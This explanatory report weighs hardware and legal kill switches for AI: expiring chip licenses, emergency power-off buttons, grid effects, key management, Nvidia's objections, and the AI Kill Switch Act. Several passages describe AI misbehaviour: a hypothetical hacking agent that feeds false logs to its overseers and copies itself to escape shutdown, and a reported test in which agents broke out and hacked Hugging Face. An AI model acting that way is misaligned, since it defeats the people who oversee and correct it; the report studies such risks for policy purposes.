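A separate stop order would let the authority act quickly without shortening the licenses. The chips could accept a signed message that sets their allowance to zero, or the authority could tell the operator to stop the job. With three-day licenses and a stop order, an operator who cooperates can halt within minutes, and one who blocks the order still runs out of permission within three days. If the network fails when the authority has no objection to the work, lawful work can continue for at least two days.

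In their plan for a global pause, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest both offline licensing and hardware that could shut down a large cluster remotely or automatically if it exceeded a set threshold.

The combination leaves a gap when somebody ignores or blocks the order. At the imagined site, three days of full use is 7.2 million accelerator-hours. An authority could shorten the gap by issuing shorter licenses to operators it doesn't trust, while giving longer ones to those with a good record. It could also let the operator save a training run before stopping, although an immediate halt would lose at most about half an hour of progress, which is a small loss in a real emergency.

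### Cutting the power instead

An authority could also order someone to cut the building's electricity, including the backup supply. This works on any accelerator, even the millions without licensing circuits, but only while it is in the building.

Many computer rooms already have a control that does this. Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, the model code for electrical wiring in the United States, calls for a way to disconnect all of a computer room's electronic equipment and air conditioning. EC&M's *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC* explains that someone must be able to do this from a single location, even when the room has an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the battery system that takes over when the grid fails.

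The purpose is fire safety. EC&M's *Exploring Requirements for Information Technology Equipment* (2006) describes a fire crew arriving with a water hose. Shutting off the main power protects them in the rest of the building, but the UPS would keep the equipment in the computer room live.

The usual control is an emergency power-off (EPO) button. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* describes one at each exit door of a server room, under a protective cover. Pressing any of them cuts all power in the room.

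According to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You*, a data center needs this control only if its designer wants to use Article 645's more lenient wiring rules instead of the code's ordinary ones. California's workplace-safety rules have a similar requirement, with at least one exception, according to the California Code of Regulations' *Disconnecting Means*.

A room with an emergency power-off (EPO) button keeps running until somebody presses it. Each button covers one room or zone, so stopping a site with several buildings could take many presses.

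TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* says accidental presses of these buttons have historically been a major cause of data center outages, usually because someone mistook the button for a door release. On August 29, 2021, the control center for New York's subway lost power. Someone had most likely pressed the EPO button, which had no protective cover, according to the official findings that Donelan (2021) shared with a mailing list for network engineers in *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*.

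People have also pressed emergency power-off (EPO) buttons on purpose. *Averting Disaster With the EPO Button* (Miller, 2007) reports that in April 2007 a disgruntled technician pressed the one at the data center that controlled California's electrical grid. The FBI called it deliberate sabotage. Officials said the outage could have disrupted power across the western United States if it had happened during business hours instead of late on a Sunday. Such a switch would be useful to an authority for the same reason it was useful to the technician, because it stops everything in the room.

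Halting the chips is less disruptive than cutting power to the whole room, because storage, networks, ordinary processors and cooling can all keep running, and staff can use them to find out what went wrong. IBM's *Unit emergency power off*, a manual for one of its older servers, warns that an emergency power-off loses all data in temporary memory. After a chip halt, data in the accelerators' own memory should survive as long as the power stays on, although a halted chip might not be able to send that data anywhere until it had a new license.

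### Who else would lose service

Suppose 20,000 of the site's accelerators were serving finished models to users instead of training. If the authority refused permission for the whole site, Petrie's basic design would stop those chips too. The company could send its users' requests to another site with spare accelerators and current licenses, unless the authority had refused it permission everywhere.

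The choice of switch also affects who else loses service. A hospital could be using a model served from the data center to transcribe consultations, while a bank keeps ordinary payment servers in the same building. Halting the accelerators would cut off the hospital's transcription but not affect the bank. Cutting the building's power would affect both, unless they have arranged a backup elsewhere.

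Companies can prepare for the loss of a data center, but it takes work. Cloudflare, which provides network services to other businesses, lost power at one of its main facilities in late 2023. Its staff then spent months preparing its services to survive a similar failure. The same facility had a second major outage on March 26, 2024, less than five months after the first, according to Cloudflare's *Major data center power failure (again)*.

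These side effects are a good reason to house training separately. If a building contains only training accelerators, an authority can refuse to renew its permission without interrupting a hospital or a bank. The threat of refusal would also be more believable, because the operator couldn't point to patients and bank customers as a reason to keep the machines on. But separation would make it harder for companies to move accelerators from serving to training when demand is low, so some expensive hardware would sit idle.

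Separate buildings wouldn't be enough, because the operator could start training on the serving hardware. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of, for example, 5,000 chips could work together on one large run. They consider limits on the connections between groups especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside, which can carry text to users but is too slow for the data that chips exchange in training. They think operators could limit connections this way with minor changes to existing technology, although inspectors would need physical access to check it.

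### Why a sudden stop is hard on the grid

Grid operators have to match generation to demand from moment to moment. If a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, generators produce more than is being used, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. Either change can damage equipment or cause other equipment to disconnect.

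This happened in Virginia on July 10, 2024, although no one had told the data centers to stop. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, describes the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The review gives the location only as the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of eastern North America, but PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and other states, places it in the area of the utility Dominion.

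At about 7 p.m., a piece of lightning protection failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line several times, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid, all of it from data centers or similar sites. The sites' own controls had switched them to backup power, and the utility's equipment hadn't disconnected any of them.

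Most of the loss came from a setting that counted dips. After three dips within a minute, a typical site with this setting switched to backup power and stayed on it until someone reconnected the site by hand. About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip and didn't return for hours. The frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, while voltage rose to 7% above nominal. NERC didn't consider either rise dangerous, but operators had to bring the voltage down.

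A larger event followed on July 22, 2026. About 2,970 MW of data center demand disconnected from the grid in Northern Virginia after a line failed. The loss raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM put the total at about 3,800 MW and restored the balance within nine minutes. A kill switch that abruptly stops some data centers can, in the same way, disconnect others that still have permission to run.

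In both events the computers probably kept working on backup power. A kill switch would stop them, but the grid would lose the demand either way. The imagined site's 150 MW is a tenth of the 2024 loss, so one halt would probably cause little trouble on a grid of that size. If ten such sites had licenses that expired at the same minute, the lost demand could come close to the 2024 total. PJM (2026) reported in November that it already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites, and it expects to add up to 30,000 MW by 2030. Not all of that is AI hardware, and halted chips still draw some power, but a halt across the region could easily exceed the 2026 event.

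A staged shutdown would give generators time to reduce their output. Letting licenses expire in groups wouldn't achieve this with synchronous training. As soon as the first group stopped, all the other chips would be waiting for it, and power use across the whole site would fall.

A method from Salpekar and colleagues could help. It divides a training run into 10 to 20 copies, called replicas, that train on different data and combine their results. If one replica fails, the others can continue. At the imagined site, each replica would contain 5,000 to 10,000 accelerators and use roughly 7.5 to 15 MW. An operator with ten replicas could stop one every three minutes and finish in half an hour, so demand on the grid would fall in ten small steps.

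Expiring licenses suit this kind of schedule because everyone knows two days ahead when the chips will stop, so the data center's operator can warn the grid operator. An immediate stop order gives no such notice. The authority could let most orders phase in the shutdown over half an hour and reserve immediate stops for emergencies, when it might have to accept some risk to the grid.

The rules for such ramps are still at an early stage. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, notes that NERC asked grid planners in a May 2026 alert to find out how fast large computing sites can raise and lower their demand. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the federal energy regulator in November. PJM's proposal would require computing sites of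 50 MW or more to stay connected through brief disturbances, starting in January 2027 for new sites, but PJM still has to develop its requirements for ramps.

The data center's power use also needs to rise gradually when it restarts. NERC warns that a large amount of demand can cause trouble if it returns all at once, and recommends that utilities agree with each large customer on how quickly its demand should return. At the imagined site, the operator could ask the grid operator how quickly it could supply the full 150 MW, then restart one replica at a time.

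## What would the switch fail to stop, and what new risks would it create?

A switch built into chips can stop only the chips that have it, and no accelerator on sale in December 2026 appears to have one. Even if manufacturers add one, finished models could keep running on older or foreign hardware, and an AI agent might move to machines the authority doesn't know about. The switch would also create a new risk that whoever controls the signing keys could turn off a large part of the world's computing power.

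### Chips already in use

The five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. About half came from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip sales cites Nvidia's chief executive as saying that the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (which includes the H100) outside China by October 2025. Those alone could fill 40 clusters of 100,000, although they belong to many owners.

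New chips quickly come to supply most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If every new chip in the world needed a license from some date, sales kept growing at that rate, and owners retired no chips, the unlicensed share of AI computing power after t years would be 1/2.5ᵗ, or 40% after one year. If sales instead stayed flat from that date, the share would fall more slowly, but still by almost half in the first year, because at the earlier growth rate all past sales add up to only about 1.1 years of sales at the latest pace.

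| Years after every new chip needs a license | Unlicensed share if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | Unlicensed share if sales stay flat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 52% |
| 2 | 16% | 35% |
| 3 | 6% | 27% |
| 4 | 3% | 21% |

These percentages are more reassuring than they should be, because the amount of unlicensed computing power doesn't shrink until owners retire the chips, and it keeps growing while engineers design the new ones. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to build a licensing device into the leading chips. If manufacturers had started in December 2026 and sales kept growing at the same rate, the unlicensed stock would be 2.5 times its present size after one year and 39 times after four. Growth may well slow before then, but the stock would still be much larger than it is now.

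Epoch AI thinks a typical Nvidia chip lasts three to six years, though its *AI Chip Sales* warns that the exact figures are controversial. Adding the one to four years of development gives four to ten years, so the last unlicensed chips would go out of use between late 2030 and late 2036. That range assumes that manufacturers stop selling the old design as soon as the new one is ready, but Nvidia began shipping the H100 in late 2022 and was still selling chips from the same Hopper generation three years later.

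Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. But older chips can still be dangerous, because developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability. A cluster of old chips may eventually be able to train a model that only the largest clusters can train today.

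New firmware could bring some existing chips under a license, with the weaknesses described earlier. For the rest, a government could impose a default-off rule by law alone, making it illegal to run a large cluster without current approval. It would have to enforce that rule through inspections and the records that cloud companies already keep for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates both methods as deployable now, but the records cover only rented hardware, and inspectors can't watch a site continuously.

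### Finished models at small sites

Training a leading model takes a huge cluster, but running a copy doesn't. The sites that can run a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that can train it, as Colgan, Bradley and colleagues point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), a Brown University paper on cutting power to AI systems.

Small sites are a serious problem for a switch in a building's power supply, because the authority has to find the building. They are less of a problem for a switch in the chip, because the chip needs a license wherever it is. The authority could stop chips at an unknown address by refusing to renew any licenses, but that would also stop everyone else's. To stop one operator, it needs a register showing which chips that operator has. *Hardware-Level Governance* considers such registers achievable in the near term, partly because very few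 factories make advanced chips.

A rule for data-center accelerators would also miss some hardware that can run models, such as the gaming GPUs that some AI practitioners use. Epoch AI leaves these out of its count of AI chips. Much of the hardware it does count is used outside the companies most likely to be closely supervised. Epoch AI reports that much of the world's AI computing power isn't used by the leading AI companies, although Anthropic and OpenAI could be using a lot more of it within a few years.

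Models also spread, because some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the files afterwards. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts these open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds and a company is refused permission to serve a model that is dangerously good at hacking, people could run a similar one on their own hardware about half a year later.

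They could also modify it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. This typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance*. For a model trained on 100,000 chips for 90 days, that would be fewer than 1,000 chips for the same period.

This gap has no good technical fix. Licensing every chip that can run a model would extend the system to an enormous number of ordinary users. Exempting small sites would protect those users but leave the gap open. So would letting serving continue under a permanent fallback, which some secure-processor designs would allow.

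### Training across distant sites

Stopping a new model is easiest if all the training happens in one place. Sites that share a training run normally have to exchange updates after every batch of data, and ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) would take 5,000 years if developers used this method over such connections.

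Newer methods need much less communication because each site trains alone for longer, then sends a compressed summary of what has changed. *Hardware-Level Governance* mentions a run, INTELLECT-1, whose sites synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

In March 2026, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, 2026) described training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet with participants who needed no advance approval. More than 70 contributors took part, according to 0G, a company with a competing system, and the model beat Meta's LLaMA-2-70B on a broad test of knowledge. The result was respectable, but Meta had released LLaMA 2 in 2023.

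In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reported an early training run for a 100-billion-parameter model, the largest run over the open internet that he knows of. It ran at about 65% of the speed of a comparable setup in one data center. 0G claims 107 billion parameters for its own system, DiLoCoX. By their developers' own accounts, then, the largest published runs are at around 100 billion parameters, though someone may have announced a bigger one by December 2026.

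Parameter counts make these projects look closer to the frontier than they are. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, an article on a cryptocurrency news site, says Orion used 48 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, in five US data centers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. A 100-billion-parameter model would therefore need 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, and Cruz reports using about 30% of that capacity, so 48 of them would need more than eight years. Orion is evidence that the method works with a large model, but not that a scattered group can fully train one in a useful time.

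A large company could do much more with these methods than volunteers can. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four separate regions of the United States, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which it describes as relatively achievable with existing links between data centers. In its tests, models trained this way performed as well as conventionally trained ones. In simulations, training also continued when some of the hardware failed. If a company used this method for a frontier model, cutting the power in one region might only slow the run. To stop it, the authority would need to know about all the sites and act against each of them.

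Licensed chips avoid much of this problem because each one stops when its own allowance runs out, wherever the others are. Distributed training is a bigger problem for controls that assume a single large site, including building-level power switches and an approval to build that applies only above a certain size. It also weakens limits on the connections between groups of chips, which Scher and Thiergart considered promising. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that such limits will remain useful for long, because researchers can now train large models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

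The most skeptical view in *Hardware-Level Governance* comes from Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so controlling it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. The published distributed training runs don't yet support that conclusion, because they use far less hardware than a frontier model needs. A company that added enough sites to match that scale would also give inspectors more to find.

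### Data centers abroad

A national law can't make a foreign operator ask for approval to run. This gap is smaller for the United States than for other countries. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so went to other countries.

A chip that needs a license to run still needs one after its owner exports it. The country that controls the licenses could therefore shut down chips in another country. That power is useful against smuggling, but it is also the main reason foreign governments might refuse to buy the chips.

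The switch couldn't stop chips that other countries make for themselves. Huawei's Ascend chips, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict Huawei's access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the others. A new license requirement also couldn't cover chips that smugglers have already delivered. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power, though the true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

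This hardware is still well behind the American frontier. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. But the longer the United States stopped its own companies from training, the less that lead would matter. An international agreement could address this if other countries required the same licenses, and those countries would then want a say in who issues them.

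### Which emergencies are still within reach

The switch would work best against a long training run on licensed chips in a known place. If the run takes 90 days, the authority has time to inspect it, argue with the developer and refuse the next license. Refusing the license wouldn't delete the weights already saved, so the authority would also have to make sure nobody copied them to unlicensed hardware.

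Stopping a finished model that runs on known hardware is harder, but possible. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading model, modifies it for commercial hacking work, and runs it on rented space in a shared data center. Over several weeks, the AI agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The original developer controls neither the modified agent nor the hardware, so it can't shut the agent down.

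Licensed chips would help here because the authority could refuse to renew permission for the firm's chips without the cooperation of the developer, the firm or the building's owner, and other customers in the building could keep working. But with three-day licenses and daily renewals, the agent would have another two to three days to cause damage unless the authority could also send a stop order.

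In this scenario, the agent also feeds the firm false activity logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. An authority that relied on those logs would keep renewing the licenses. Default-off protects against a "stop" message not being delivered, but it doesn't help if nobody notices that one is needed. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system might deceive, persuade or coerce the people who would otherwise shut it down. It could try the same on the people who renew the licenses.

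The switch is least useful against an agent that has already copied itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues think cutting the power is unlikely to work if the agent can set itself up on new machines before anyone detects it and orders a shutdown. Expiring licenses have the same limitation, because the authority would have to refuse permission to every chip the agent might be using, including chips that defenders needed for finding it. Even then, the agent could still run on unlicensed chips.

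### Nvidia's objection

These gaps mean a switch might not help enough, and Nvidia argues that it would also do harm. In August 2025, the company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which rejects both hidden access to its chips and built-in controls that could disable them remotely. It notes that people use Nvidia's GPUs in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, as well as AI data centers. It argues that a control that could disable those chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

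Nvidia's main technical argument is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Good security uses several layers so that one flaw can't bring down the whole system, and companies normally hurry to fix flaws that let outsiders interfere with their products. A mandatory switch would give outsiders a way to interfere that the owner couldn't remove. Nvidia compares this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

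The security blocks in Petrie's design make unauthorized use harder, but they don't protect a lawful owner from a wrongful shutdown, because they all depend on licenses from the same authority. If the authority's signing service fails for long enough, every chip stops. His security goals include preventing wrongful shutdowns and secret leaks of data, and he acknowledges that a flaw in the blocks could prevent legitimate use.

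Nvidia's objection applies more strongly to the secure-processor design. According to *Hardware-Level Governance*, putting enforcement in one protected processor makes enforcement easier to harden but creates a single point of failure. Some versions would permanently disable the chip if they detected tampering, so a false alarm could destroy an expensive accelerator.

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while leaving the government a way to read them. The government kept the means to recover each chip's encryption key, an arrangement called key escrow. Security researchers found serious flaws in the system, and Nvidia says the existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

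The comparison to Clipper is partly unfair. Clipper was meant for surveillance, and a stolen key could expose private conversations. An operating license controls whether the chip runs, and the key that signs it can't decrypt the owner's data. Nvidia also writes about secret backdoors and controls that work without the user's knowledge, but a licensing law would be public and every buyer would know about it.

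The two systems are more alike in other ways. Both concentrate valuable keys in a few places, and both build a government's power into a product it doesn't own. Clipper's designers planned to divide each key between two federal agencies so that neither could use it alone, but this didn't satisfy critics who distrusted the federal government as a whole. A proposal for several AI chip key holders would face the same objection if all the holders answered to one country.

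Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells chips worldwide and a kill switch could drive customers away. It is more willing to check where its chips are than to add a kill switch. In November 2026, as Congress prepared to question its chief executive about exports to China, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify the location of its chips, according to Lau and colleagues. This is consistent with what Nvidia said about kill switches, since a location check can't turn a chip off.

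### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia's warning about trust followed a dispute with China, one of its largest foreign markets. Nvidia designed the H20, a heavily downgraded chip, for China under US export rules and first shipped it in February 2024. Analysts estimated that it shipped about 1 million that year. The US government stopped the exports in April 2025 and partly relaxed its restrictions later that year.

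On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, but published no technical evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. Nvidia denied that the chip had one, and published its wider argument against kill switches a few days later.

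The dispute shows that a proposal in Washington can be enough to raise suspicion about chips already on sale, though it isn't evidence that a kill switch existed. China's government may also have made the accusation because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American hardware. An actual off-switch would make the suspicion much harder to dismiss, because Nvidia could no longer tell its customers that no such control existed.

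A lot of money is at stake. Epoch AI estimates that versions of Nvidia's chips made for China accounted for around 15% of its sales while exports were legal. Buyers in other countries could have the same worry. *Hardware-Level Governance* rates remote disabling as politically "speculative", lower than it rates the technology, because the practice would concentrate power over other countries' computing in a few chip-producing states.

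### Stolen and destroyed keys

The authority's private signing keys are the most sensitive part of any licensing system. Someone who stole one could issue unlimited licenses that the chips would accept as valid. Stealing a key doesn't damage any chips, so the theft might go unnoticed until an unauthorized cluster was running.

If a key were destroyed and nobody could sign new licenses, the chips would stop permanently when their current licenses ran out. Petrie's blocks have the matching public key permanently wired in, so the authority couldn't simply replace a lost key. Epoch AI puts the average price of a Hopper chip at about $25,000. At that price, disabling 100,000 chips would mean a loss of about $2.5 billion, not counting the rest of the data center.

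**Several key holders.** Petrie suggests splitting the power to sign licenses among independent parties. If any k of n holders can issue a license together, a thief needs k keys, and the chips can keep running as long as no more than n − k keys are lost.

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must obtain | Keys that can be lost without stopping the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 4 |
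| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 |

Requiring all five signatures gives the best protection against theft but the worst against lost keys, so requiring three of five is a compromise. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least three are stolen that year is about 1 in 100,000. But the thefts might not be independent. If all five holders used the same equipment, a single flaw in it could expose every key.

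A key holder who doesn't answer has the same effect as one who refuses. *Hardware-Level Governance* lists this among the open problems of multiparty control, along with choosing the holders and managing their keys, and notes that no prototype exists. Counting silence as consent would keep the chips running, but they would no longer be off by default.

**Offline storage and backups.** Petrie recommends keeping the keys in hardware security modules and storing encrypted backups in different places. The modules are tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without revealing the key. Backups protect against fire or sabotage, but each one is another copy to guard.

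A key kept entirely offline is safer, but it can't easily sign the volume of licenses that Petrie's blocks require. If 20 million chips each had 10,000 blocks and every block needed a new license daily, the authority would have to produce about 2.3 million signatures a second. Other security systems commonly keep a master key offline and use it to approve temporary keys for everyday signing. To work this way, Petrie's blocks would have to check both keys' signatures, which his basic design doesn't let them do.

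**Separate keys for each batch of chips** limit the damage from one theft or loss. The smallest unauthorized cluster that Petrie wants to prevent has about 10,000 chips. With batches of that size, a fleet of 20 million chips would need 2,000 keys, and splitting each key among five holders would create 10,000 pieces to protect. Larger batches would be easier to manage, but one stolen key for 100,000 chips could be enough to run a cluster as large as the leading ones.

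**Openly audited designs** deal with the worry that the switch might do something its makers haven't disclosed. Petrie wants the blocks to be small enough for outsiders to check, and suggests proving mathematically that the circuits behave as intended. He also proposes taking apart a sample of finished chips so that auditors can confirm they match the published design. The secure-processor proposals recommend starting from open-source security hardware, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, for the same reason.

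Together, these measures reasonably address the fear that a single thief or accident could defeat the whole system, and part of the complaint about secret backdoors. They don't make a hardware flaw easy to fix after the chips have been sold, or prevent legitimate key holders from misusing their power.

### What foreign buyers would still have to accept

An audit can't remove a foreign buyer's main concern, which is that it could be cut off in a dispute with Washington. If auditors confirm that an American chip contains no hidden functions and stops only when its license runs out, they also confirm that withholding a new license would stop it.

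Giving the buyer's government one of the keys may not be enough to let it keep its own chips running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests requiring approval from all or most of a chosen group of governments. If a license needs three signatures out of five, the buyer's government can't get one when three of the others refuse. It can be sure of getting a license only if any one key holder can issue it. But then the others can't stop it from training whatever it likes, so the system no longer restrains any government that holds a key.

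A country might still accept the risk of being outvoted if its rivals accepted the same risk. The agreement would have to cover every member's chips, including those in the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, is a common model for such proposals, but it works with its members' consent and can't shut down their reactors remotely.

A buyer who doesn't accept these terms can look for other chips. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites a game-theoretic model of export controls by Yoon and colleagues, in which very strict controls can backfire by speeding up a rival country's chip development. Off-switches could have the same effect. If American chips came with a foreign veto over their use, governments would have another reason to pay for domestic chips, even slower ones, and the licenses would then cover a smaller share of the world's hardware.

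## What shutdown powers have legislatures proposed, and are they default-off?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The internal test prompted models to attempt complex attacks to measure their hacking ability. The agents combined a version of GPT with a model OpenAI had not yet released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that they had also accessed four other online services, MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports. More than 1,000 agents coordinated with each other and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders'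 office. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

Their bill would create a stop order, as would a proposal in the British Parliament to let a minister shut down data centers. Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closer to default-off, because developing the most advanced AI would be illegal until a new federal department had written rules for it. Based on their published descriptions, none of these proposals would require a chip or a building to shut itself down when permission runs out.

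### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Lieu's office posted a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) that is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Lieu was therefore already working on the bill, and the breach gave him an occasion to introduce it.

The draft covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour to rent an accelerator, $100 million would buy 40 million accelerator-hours. A site with 100,000 accelerators would use that up in about 17 days, so a 90-day training run there would easily pass the threshold.

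A company is covered if it offers such a system to others, for instance through a website or a programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and other non-commercial uses are exempt. Read literally, the revenue test could also exempt the newest models, because a model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026. A court might instead count a company's revenue from all its large models together. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so it could remove this exemption.

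Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the system from producing answers
- cut off all its users
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down

DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures for less serious risks, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. Moving to an earlier version could matter to a hospital that depends on the system, and the draft would require DHS to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

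These abilities mostly concern services for users. The draft doesn't mention stopping a training run, and it wouldn't cover a company that offered nothing to outsiders. An order to shut down a released model might prevent the company from training that model further, but it probably wouldn't apply to a new model being trained in the same building.

DHS could give an order only after a "covered incident". The draft lists four kinds:

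- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from the tools that monitor it or shut it down
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the draft calls a loss-of-control scenario

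A company would have 15 days to report such an incident after learning of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determine that an incident had occurred, and order a proportionate response. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the draft allows an order only after a listed incident has occurred. Since a loss of control counts even if it does no damage, the Secretary could still act before anyone is hurt.

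The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. DHS would then verify compliance, by audit or inspection if necessary. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the Secretary decided. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

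Under the draft, a system can keep running unless DHS orders it shut down. The draft sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting one, so the system then stays off unless DHS acts again.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earned $500 million from its system would owe all of it after 25 days of defiance. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be about 15% of daily revenue, and it might choose to pay for a few days rather than comply. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to intervene, which would probably worry such a company more than the fines.

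### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu's July draft probably would not cover the breakout by OpenAI's agents. The incidents it lists count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were in a test when they broke out.

Lieu could reply that the draft defines red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as testing in a controlled environment. Once the agents were inside another company's servers, the environment was no longer controlled. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the term still covers a test after it goes wrong.

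The bill also might not have covered the unreleased model, because it applies to technology that a company offers to others. OpenAI already offered GPT models to the public, so the bill might have covered only part of the combination that attacked Hugging Face.

It's also arguable whether the agents pursued an unintended goal. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favors lighter regulation, told Reason that by most accounts the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". OpenAI had told the models to carry out attacks, though presumably not on Hugging Face. The draft's examples of lost control include a system that gets around monitoring or changes safety restrictions without authorization, and breaking out of a test environment could well qualify.

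Even a covered breach might not have led to an order in time. Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. If the company had then used all of its 15 days to report, DHS might not have learned of it until around four weeks after it began. In fact, OpenAI went public much sooner.

A developer may deliberately try to get a model to resist shutdown, to learn whether it can. Exempting such tests makes sense because the developer might run fewer of them if it had to report to DHS each time the model resisted and risk an emergency order. A narrower exemption could protect these tests but end as soon as a system reaches a computer outside the test. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still listed the bill's application to a case like Hugging Face as an open question.

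### Arguments over the American bill

The bill's supporters say it fills a gap in the law. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models in an emergency. This is a strong argument for requiring companies to have that ability. The ability would be useful even if DHS never issued an order, because a company whose service runs at dozens of sites might otherwise discover during an emergency that it had no reliable way to stop all of them.

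The US government can also stop a model without a dedicated law, but only clumsily. In June 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find and exploit software flaws. The controls restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Roll Call reports that the department lifted the controls later that month.

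A graduated power could have targeted the hacking ability alone. But Lieu's bill may not have provided one in that case, because a weakness in a model's safeguards doesn't by itself match any incident the bill covers.

Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. The procedure supports his view, since the Secretary has to learn of the incident, consult two other officials and make a determination before the company has to act. A company that has kept the ability to shut down can do so on its own in the meantime, though it may have reasons to wait.

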